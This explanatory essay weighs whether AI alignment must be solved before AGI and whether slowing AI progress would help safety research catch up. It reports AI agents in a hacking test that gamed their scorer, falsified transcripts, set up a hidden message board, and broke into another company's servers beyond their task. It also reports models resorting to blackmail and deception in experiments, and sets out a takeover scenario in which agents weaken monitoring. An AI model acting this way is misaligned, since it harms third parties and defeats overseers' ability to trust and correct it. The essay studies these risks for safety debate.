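# Must alignment be solved before AGI, and would slower AI progress give safety research time to catch up?

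## What "solving alignment before AGI" means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including in situations not covered in training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build it. Some researchers argue that alignment must be solved before AGI is built, because a capable system with the wrong goals might prevent people from correcting it. Others expect to solve alignment in stages, over successive generations of models. Many who worry that AGI will come first also want AI progress to slow down, to give safety research more time.

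People on both sides use "solved", "AGI" and "before" in several senses, and some of their disagreement goes away once they say which they mean.

### How the systems come about

Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, has it guess what comes next, and adjusts the values after each guess to make better guesses more likely. Later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or answering a user. People, other models or automatic checks score the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quoted by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*,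 said this was a first for OpenAI.

Developers choose a model's training text, tasks and scoring, then observe how it behaves, but nobody writes its goals into it. Alignment is a research problem because good behaviour in tests is only indirect evidence of what a model will do elsewhere. Two networks can behave the same way on every training task and still behave differently on a task outside training.

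A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The user sets a goal, the model picks an action (such as searching for something, editing a file or clicking a button), the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Until recently, an agent needed a custom connector for each program it used. Brockman describes Astra as close to a universal connector, able to operate almost any software a person can.

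Capability research is work that makes AI systems more able. Safety research is work that lowers the chance that they cause serious harm. It includes alignment, interpretability (finding out what goes on inside the network) and testing. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

Much of AI research is programming, in which researchers write an experiment, run it, read the results and change something. Agents now do a good deal of this work, so each generation of models helps build the next. 卜 reports that OpenAI also used AI to help design its own chip. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this within a few years, based on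 internal results. AI systems could also do safety research, which is why some people think the alignment problem may partly solve itself and others think it will become uncontrollable.

### Before what?

"Before AGI" can mean before human-level AI, before AI that automates AI research, or before superintelligence, depending on the speaker. The case for solving alignment first is much stronger for some of these than for others.

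People can still more or less check a human-level AI. A reviewer with enough time can follow its code or its argument, and institutions have long experience of limiting the damage that untrustworthy humans do. Human-level AI differs from humans in speed and number, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. An alignment failure at this level could do great harm, but it looks like harm that people could notice and correct.

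AI that automates AI research might arrive before fully human-level AI, because programming is among the things models do best. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses its forecasts on this kind of AI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), which compares three forecasting groups, describes the project's milestone as an "automated coder", a system that can do an AI company's programming in place of people. From that point, the time between AI generations may shrink. Systems whose own alignment is in doubt would also be building their successors, and perhaps checking them. Alignment methods that suffice for an assistant under human supervision might not suffice for systems doing this work.

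Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses nearly the same definition. He excludes only tasks such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can be much better than a competent player, and he includes systems that only just meet the definition. People could not follow the work of such a system even with plenty of time, and they might not be able to recover from a failure. The argument that the first attempt has to succeed is about AI of this kind.

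So a person can consistently believe that alignment must be solved before superintelligence but doesn't have to be solved before human-level AI. How reassuring that position is depends on the time between the two. If there are several years, researchers could develop their methods on human-level systems. If AI that automates AI research leads to superintelligence within months, alignment would in practice have to be solved before that automation starts.

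### What would count as solved

On the most demanding reading, "solved" means having a general theory, with methods that would work at any level of capability and reasons to trust them at every level. Carlsmith calls a closely related standard "safety at all scales". It requires that people be able to proceed safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, but leaves open whether the same techniques would have to work the whole way. He also describes "complete alignment", in which AI systems fully share the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection.

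Carlsmith thinks neither standard is necessary. The case for complete alignment, as he reconstructs it, assumes that nobody could contain a superintelligence from outside, that it would break simple rules such as "don't lie" when they got in the way of its long-term aims, that it would resist correction, and that any small error in its values would ruin the future. He takes none of these for granted. On safety at all scales, he argues that people today do not need to plan for the most powerful AI possible if they can get honest help from the first superintelligent systems. Those systems might report that they see no safe way to go further, but in that case, he says, unaided humans would not have found one either. This is a good reply provided the help is honest, and ensuring that it is honest is most of the problem.

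Carlsmith's own definition is more modest and starts from what he calls a loss of control. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. People lose control when this happens so widely, and with so little success in correcting it, that rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world and humanity has died out or no longer has a say. Many AIs with different aims could bring this about while fighting among themselves, without any one of them planning it. The definition doesn't cover a dictator telling an AI to invade a neighbouring country or a society freely handing power to AIs, however badly either turns out.

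Carlsmith then sorts the possible outcomes by whether anyone builds superintelligent agents and whether people become able to use such agents' main abilities safely.

| Outcome | Superintelligent agents exist? | People can safely use their main abilities? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem avoided | No | Does not arise | No |
| Problem handled | Yes | No, only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions | No |
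| Problem solved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failure | Usually | Does not matter | Yes |

People might be able to avoid the problem and still get what superintelligence could offer, such as cures for diseases. Carlsmith lists substitutes: AI that does not act as an agent, AI that is superhuman in only a few areas, agents that pursue only short-term results, and detailed computer emulations of human brains. These might be slower or more expensive. He calls an outcome that keeps people safe but forgoes the main benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if he had to.

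Carlsmith's definition requires that superintelligent agents exist and that people can safely draw on their main abilities, so nobody can solve the problem in his sense before then. Developers could still have methods in advance, along with good evidence that the methods will work. A solution may also come too late to help, since one company could have a safe superintelligence while a rogue system from elsewhere is already loose or less careful rivals hold most of the power. Carlsmith accepts this and deliberately leaves the stability of the wider world out of his definition.

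AI companies mostly work to a standard between a general theory and no solution at all, which is methods good enough for the next generation of systems. Carlsmith (2026) says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the AIs of the next stage will not destroy humanity. In the interview that 卜 reports, Brockman similarly describes safety, alignment and capability as parallel requirements on each model, and says that safety and alignment are becoming the bottleneck.

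On this reading, developers have to solve alignment again for every generation of AI, and they have to know beforehand whether the old methods will carry over. Carlsmith calls this knowledge "risk evaluation", meaning the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in capability would be. He lists it beside "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company with good safety methods but poor risk evaluation could develop capabilities that its methods can't make safe, and learn this only afterwards.

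Capability restraint also provides enough safety without a solution, for as long as it lasts, because people who do not know how to build a system safely can choose not to build it. In the earlier essay, Carlsmith described the world at the time as "avoiding" the problem, though perhaps not for much longer. By his definition of superintelligence, the world was still avoiding it in December 2026.

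### Do the models of late 2026 count as AGI?

Brockman closed the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In an interview published the next day, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

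Neither of them named a definition or a test. In the same interview, Brockman said that most people might draw the line at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the launch remark as a guess that people will one day look back on this as the start of a period, and prefers to call Astra itself "proto-AGI". Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

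The evidence in favour is strong where a machine can check the answer. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from the same ten days, and adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment by trial and error, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, warned that a full score is not proof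 of AGI.

Astra has more trouble with work that resembles an ordinary job. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which imitates office processes, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of complex professional tasks. Reliability is a large part of the problem. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. The essay also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

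Whether this counts as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the office scores make it hard to argue that Astra meets that definition. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped bring the term AGI into use, has a scale with more levels. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole human range, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and superintelligence comes after that. Current models don't fit neatly on this scale because they contribute to exceptional feats in mathematics but still fail at some tasks near the bottom of the human range.

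Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes what he calls the Einstein Test. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the test as training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity independently, as Einstein had done by 1915. A proof does not meet this standard if people chose the problem and suggested the first strategy.

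Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year, the estimate had been three to five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports an interview in which Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

Other forecasts are much further apart. The State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI for 2027 but does not define it. Lee fairly complains that nobody can score a prediction without a definition. The experts and forecasters on a panel called LEAP gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. They answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and the autumn's results in mathematics, so they may have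 changed their minds since.

If Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has arrived, it came before alignment was solved, since nobody has a general theory of alignment and current methods still sometimes fail. That would refute the claim that AGI without solved alignment leads to immediate catastrophe, and it would make "before AGI" useless as a deadline.

It does not show that alignment can wait. The fear is about systems that could evade correction and defeat the people trying to stop them, and we can't tell from the label "AGI" whether Astra is one. A few months without disaster is a short record. The failures at office work are not very reassuring either, because a system could be superhuman at breaking into computers long before it could run a shop. Carlsmith thinks AI that falls short of superintelligence overall will probably be far better than humans in some important areas, and will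 bring some of the same difficulties early.

### The two questions

It is therefore better to tie the deadline to what a system can do than to whether people call it AGI. The first question is then whether developers must have methods that would keep a system from going rogue, and reliable evidence that those methods work, before they build one that could escape human correction. If they must, can they get both in stages, by working on weaker systems and with the help of those systems?

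In the second question, a slowdown means any reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Safety research "catches up" when the most capable system that developers know how to handle safely is at least as capable as the one they are about to build. A slowdown that holds back safety research as much as capability research only postpones the same gap. So the question is how much a slowdown of a given length, at a given stage of development, would lower the chance of a loss of control, given that the slowdown might break down, and how that reduction compares with the downsides of delay.

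## The argument that alignment must come first

The argument for solving alignment first has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will be misaligned unless its developers know how to prevent this.
2. Above some level of capability, a misaligned system can cause a loss of control that people cannot undo.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system above that level.
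4. Once such a system is possible, somebody will build and use it.

If all four are true, developers need reliable methods before that system exists. They can learn from failures on earlier systems, but they have to succeed on this one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and developed much of the argument, calls this attempt the "first critical try".

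### How the argument developed

The idea is more than twenty years old. *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2004 message to SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. It said that somebody had to build a "Friendly AI" before somebody else hacked together a program that rapidly improved itself, and that the self-improving program was easier to build.

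Yudkowsky (2008) made the case at length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described two ways developers could fail. They might choose a bad goal, for example by programming an AI to bring about their favourite political system in the mistaken belief that it would make people happy. Or they might choose a good goal and wrongly assume that a system that pursued it in testing would pursue it elsewhere. He advised them to assume that the AI could become all-powerful, because a design that would hurt people if it had unlimited power was a bad design anyway. He also thought that becoming outstanding at anything takes at least about ten years, so he wanted future researchers to start training long before the need was urgent.

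By 2022 Yudkowsky was much gloomier. On 1 April he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He gave his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.

In the text on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky asks for much less than perfection. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one world-changing task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares the missing knowledge to a discovery about neural networks. For decades most networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler function, which returns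 positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise, worked better. He expects the alignment methods that really work to be simple too, but he doesn't expect people to find them in time without the usual unlimited retries. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he guessed that the work could take thirty years or more.

The best-known version of this argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reproduces, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current techniques, everyone will die. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, the first part gives the basic case, the second tells a fictional story of how disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk,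 describes roughly the first two thirds as the same story that people were telling on blogs and mailing lists between 2005 and 2008. The advice has changed more than the argument, since in 2008 Yudkowsky wanted more people to work on Friendly AI, and now he and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, regard the book as the closest thing to a canonical statement of the case, but complain that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Their complaint is fair when applied to the final catastrophe, since nobody could observe it and then report it. But people can examine the premises separately, and some of them imply predictions about existing systems.

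### Would training produce misaligned AI?

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with two claims. The first, which he calls orthogonality, is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone will not make it kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions from people who might interfere. For example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could use the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

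These claims explain why a misaligned system would be dangerous, but he also needs a claim about training to show that developers are likely to end up with one. Developers can't give a system the means to kill everyone, see whether it does, and then adjust it. They have to train it where mistakes are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where mistakes would be dangerous.

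The usual objection is that current training already produces roughly aligned systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (May 2026) describes how some researchers came to think so. In the 2010s, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Language models start from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up an understanding of those values from it. Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso found this convincing and quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40 to 50 percent to 5 to 8 percent, even assuming no further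 progress on alignment.

The reply is that a model can understand what people want and still do something else. The later stages of training reward it for succeeding at tasks, which it can sometimes do by cheating. In experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour, models have resorted to blackmail, deception and cheating. Current training seems to produce systems that usually behave well but sometimes behave badly, which makes a uniformly hostile superintelligence look less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. The premise could still hold, because a single lapse by a capable enough system might be disastrous.

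### One critical attempt or many small ones

Yudkowsky defines the dangerous level by what a system can do. One of his examples is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them. Another is an AI that can manipulate people so well that communicating with them is enough to make it dangerous. If a system like this is misaligned, he expects it to kill everyone, leaving nobody to fix the mistake.

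Yudkowsky gives several reasons why methods that worked earlier might fail at this point. A more intelligent system has options that weaker ones lacked, so problems can appear for the first time, or return after developers thought they had fixed them. Deception is the most troublesome example, because a system that can deceive its developers can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky guesses, admittedly from ignorance, that deception is about average in how early it appears among the alignment problems of superintelligence, which would mean that around half of those problems appear only after systems have begun to deceive. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all, since a system has to be very powerful before it has a real opportunity to overthrow its makers.

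Developers can try to produce such problems early, on purpose. Transformer describes research on "model organisms", models that researchers make misaligned in order to study them, much as biologists study fruit flies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them because they let researchers test solutions repeatedly. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help. But the researchers would have to predict all the important problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real systems.

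A more basic objection is that progress is gradual. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on the last one will probably work on the next, or fail only slightly. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. Garriga-Alonso goes further and thinks people can fail many times and still be all right. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power that nobody could stop it. His reasons are that new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that developers often retrain and replace their models, which makes it less clear that any one model could carry out a long-term plan.

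A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can learn from and the failure that "kills the observer". However small the steps, some system will be the first that could defeat every attempt to correct it, and developers will have tested their methods only on systems they could still correct.

This is true, but small steps still help, because the methods don't have to generalise as far. How much they help depends on whether the behaviour that matters changes as smoothly as the capabilities do. A model's test scores might rise by a few points while a plan that used to be hopeless becomes feasible. Even the defenders of gradual improvement think the hardest part is still to come. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful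 than humans, because the range of things it could do then expands so much. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman.

Advancing in smaller steps also means taking more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that developers build five generations of AI above the dangerous level and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the chance per generation is 1 percent, the total is about 5 percent. Dividing a large advance into smaller ones makes people safer only if the risk of each step falls enough to offset the larger number of steps.

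Others object to the second premise, that a failure could be beyond repair. So far people have been able to switch off a misbehaving model, retrain it or restrict what it can reach. But to correct a failure, somebody has to notice it, understand it and act while they still can. Weak systems leave plenty of evidence of their failures, but a superintelligence that understood how its opponents could use that evidence would try not to leave any. The failures of today's models are visible enough to learn from, but nobody knows how long that will last.

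### Refusing to build

In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky defended the last premise, which seems the easiest to reject because nobody has to build a system they can't control. He argued that graphics processors are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders hold back, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

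He argued that the leading developer can't settle for a weak, safe system either, because someone else will soon build a strong one. The developer would need what he called a "pivotal use", a single act that stops everyone else from building unaligned AGI. His example was to "burn all GPUs", which he used to indicate how powerful the system would have to be, though he didn't advocate doing it. He believed that any AI able to do that could also kill everyone.

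Developers have long used the excuse that if they delay for safety, others who care less about it will get there first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky suggested that a rival's success feels real to these developers in a way that killing billions by their own mistake does not. The excuse still has some basis. Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 percent, because its staff and computing power would go to its competitors. He therefore prefers a slowdown that all the companies agree to.

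If governments agreed by treaty to stop, the fourth premise would be false for as long as the treaty held. That would not refute the claim that alignment must come first, because refusing to build a system until it can be made safe is one way of putting alignment first. The first three premises concern what has to happen before the dangerous system exists, and the fourth adds a deadline.

### How certain does the argument have to be?

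Yudkowsky says that practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. This assumes that failure would be irreversible and that methods developed on weaker systems wouldn't carry over to dangerously powerful ones. Many of his opponents accept that a sufficiently powerful system could cause irreversible harm. They mostly dispute the second assumption, which matters more to the argument. If the methods do carry over, developers can reach the dangerous level using what they learned from weaker systems, without a general theory. If they don't, a good record on weaker systems offers little protection. The second assumption also has less direct evidence, since nobody has yet built a system on which to test it.

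The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether existing alignment methods work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that somebody builds the system, a 50 percent chance that existing methods fail on it, an 80 percent chance that it is misaligned if they fail, and a 50 percent chance that the resulting failure is irreversible. Multiplying these gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If the methods have only a 10 percent chance of failing, the result is 3.6 percent, and if they have a 90 percent chance, it is about 32 percent.

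If the premises are only probable, the conclusion is that building the system without reliable methods is a gamble rather than certain death, and that developers should wait if waiting would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of delay. It might still be a terrible gamble. Dalrymple's reduced estimate of the chance of human extinction is 5–8 percent, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who believes safe AI is possible, says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring it down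 to 7 percent.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company, though nobody had directed them to. It is the best-documented case so far of misaligned AI doing something serious, and people on both sides of the debate have cited it as evidence.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. They could reach one shared service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of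 the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly known model, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and most of what followed came from agents stuck on one of those 198.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Two of the investigators were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, was from Redwood. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the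 names of Artifactory folders, where other agents could see them. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote on finding it. More than 50 agents were using the board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

The agents found a way to cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI's version didn't include it, and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

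Agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring and falsify their own transcripts. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators redacted part of the name), handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, persuading them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. At least 96 transcripts contained "spoofed" actions, where the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests.

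The agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers disclose secrets, and then found a way to run their own commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines.

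Many of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One reasoned that it was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

### How OpenAI found out, and what it repaired

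Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, when neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. By 19 July agents had also gained full control of a cluster of machines inside OpenAI, and an alert about unusual activity there started the investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

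OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since 12 May, when one of them asked for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. This also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents had built a new board.

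OpenAI responded much more strongly after 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment, shut down the whole family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the adjusted values that make up each network. It also paused some training of models meant for release and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, though it still launched GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing its report. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that stop when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

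OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that giving the models the instructions and software set-up of the public ChatGPT product can make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

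### Two readings of the same failure

Optimists see this as how learning from mistakes is supposed to work. The agents harmed no OpenAI customers, people found out what had gone wrong, and the company fixed it. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares the test to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. The writer Cal Newport argued in July, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, that no agent had gone "rogue". He said that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

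Newport was right about the sloppiness. His other point looks weaker since the August reports, because the task was to exploit one particular program and the agents knew that Hugging Face was outside the task. Hanania's comparison to a crash test leaves out that this test harmed someone who wasn't part of it. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. This supports the premise that capable systems become misaligned unless their developers know how to prevent it.

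Pessimists see the incident as an early version of the failure they have been predicting. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares it with cheating that researchers had documented six months before, when single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. She says that, compared with those cases, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. They then recruit newer, more capable models, weaken the monitoring, and gain control of the company's work as its staff hand more of it over to AI. She wrote at the end of August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027. She also fears there may not be another warning this clear, because these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide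 from people.

The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little damage the agents did. Alexander answers that a mild cough as the first symptom shouldn't reassure a patient with early cancer. His answer is good only if the problem will grow, which depends on whether OpenAI's repairs keep working as its models improve. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough.

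The events before 20 July are evidence against the idea that people will correct any failure they can see. OpenAI's staff saw signs of this failure for nearly two months. The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and partly because Hugging Face shut out the rest. These agents were pursuing a good score on a test, but agents pursuing their own continued operation would have had the same weeks to secure it.

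People also need to be able to investigate a failure to learn from it. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so the METR and Redwood team relied heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. According to a footnote quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of these AI analysts reviewed a malicious code change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators caught the error because they looked at the case themselves, and they found no sign that either analyst had done this on purpose.

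## Whether partial solutions and AI researchers can close the gap

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more material than they could read, so they gave much of it to AI agents. AI companies hope to do something similar with alignment research. Developers would align each generation of models well enough that it can safely help them align the next, so they wouldn't need a finished solution before building more capable systems.

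### How the loop would work

Suppose a company has a model it can handle safely. It runs thousands of copies as researchers, which look for ways the next model might go wrong and invent and test training methods. People check the results and use the best methods on the next model. If that model passes its tests, copies of it take over the research and start on the model after that. The company doesn't have to work out today how to align a superintelligence, because it will have much better researchers by the time it needs the answer.

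Using AI to do alignment research works only if the AI is honest about its research. A model with minor faults could still be useful if people caught its mistakes, but one that aimed to pass its goals on to its successor might deliberately recommend flawed methods. People must also be able to tell good alignment research from bad, because an honest AI could still mislead them by mistake.

Safety also has to improve at least as fast as capability. Let C be the capability of the model a company is about to build, and S the highest capability it knows how to handle safely, measured on the same scale. The company can go ahead as long as S is at least C. Suppose S starts 10 points ahead, and each generation raises C by 10 points and S by 8. The margin shrinks by 2 points each time and is gone after five generations. If each generation raised S by 12 points instead, the margin would grow.

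Nobody has such a scale. Companies can measure roughly how capable their models are, but they have no direct way to measure S.

### Why AI researchers would still need time

Carlsmith calls safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint the three "security factors". Safety progress raises S, risk evaluation measures S and C, and capability restraint holds C down when S has fallen behind. AI researchers could help with safety progress, and with risk evaluation by searching new models for faults. But if they report that they need another six months, someone still has to be able to delay the next model that long.

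Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is very important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. But he thinks the time available still matters even if AIs do most or all of the work. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, and Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those cases.

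Automating research could make delaying new models more useful. If AI made safety research five times faster, delaying the next model by one month would allow as much safety work as five months did before. But if capability research also became five times faster and nobody slowed it down, safety researchers would be no better placed than before.

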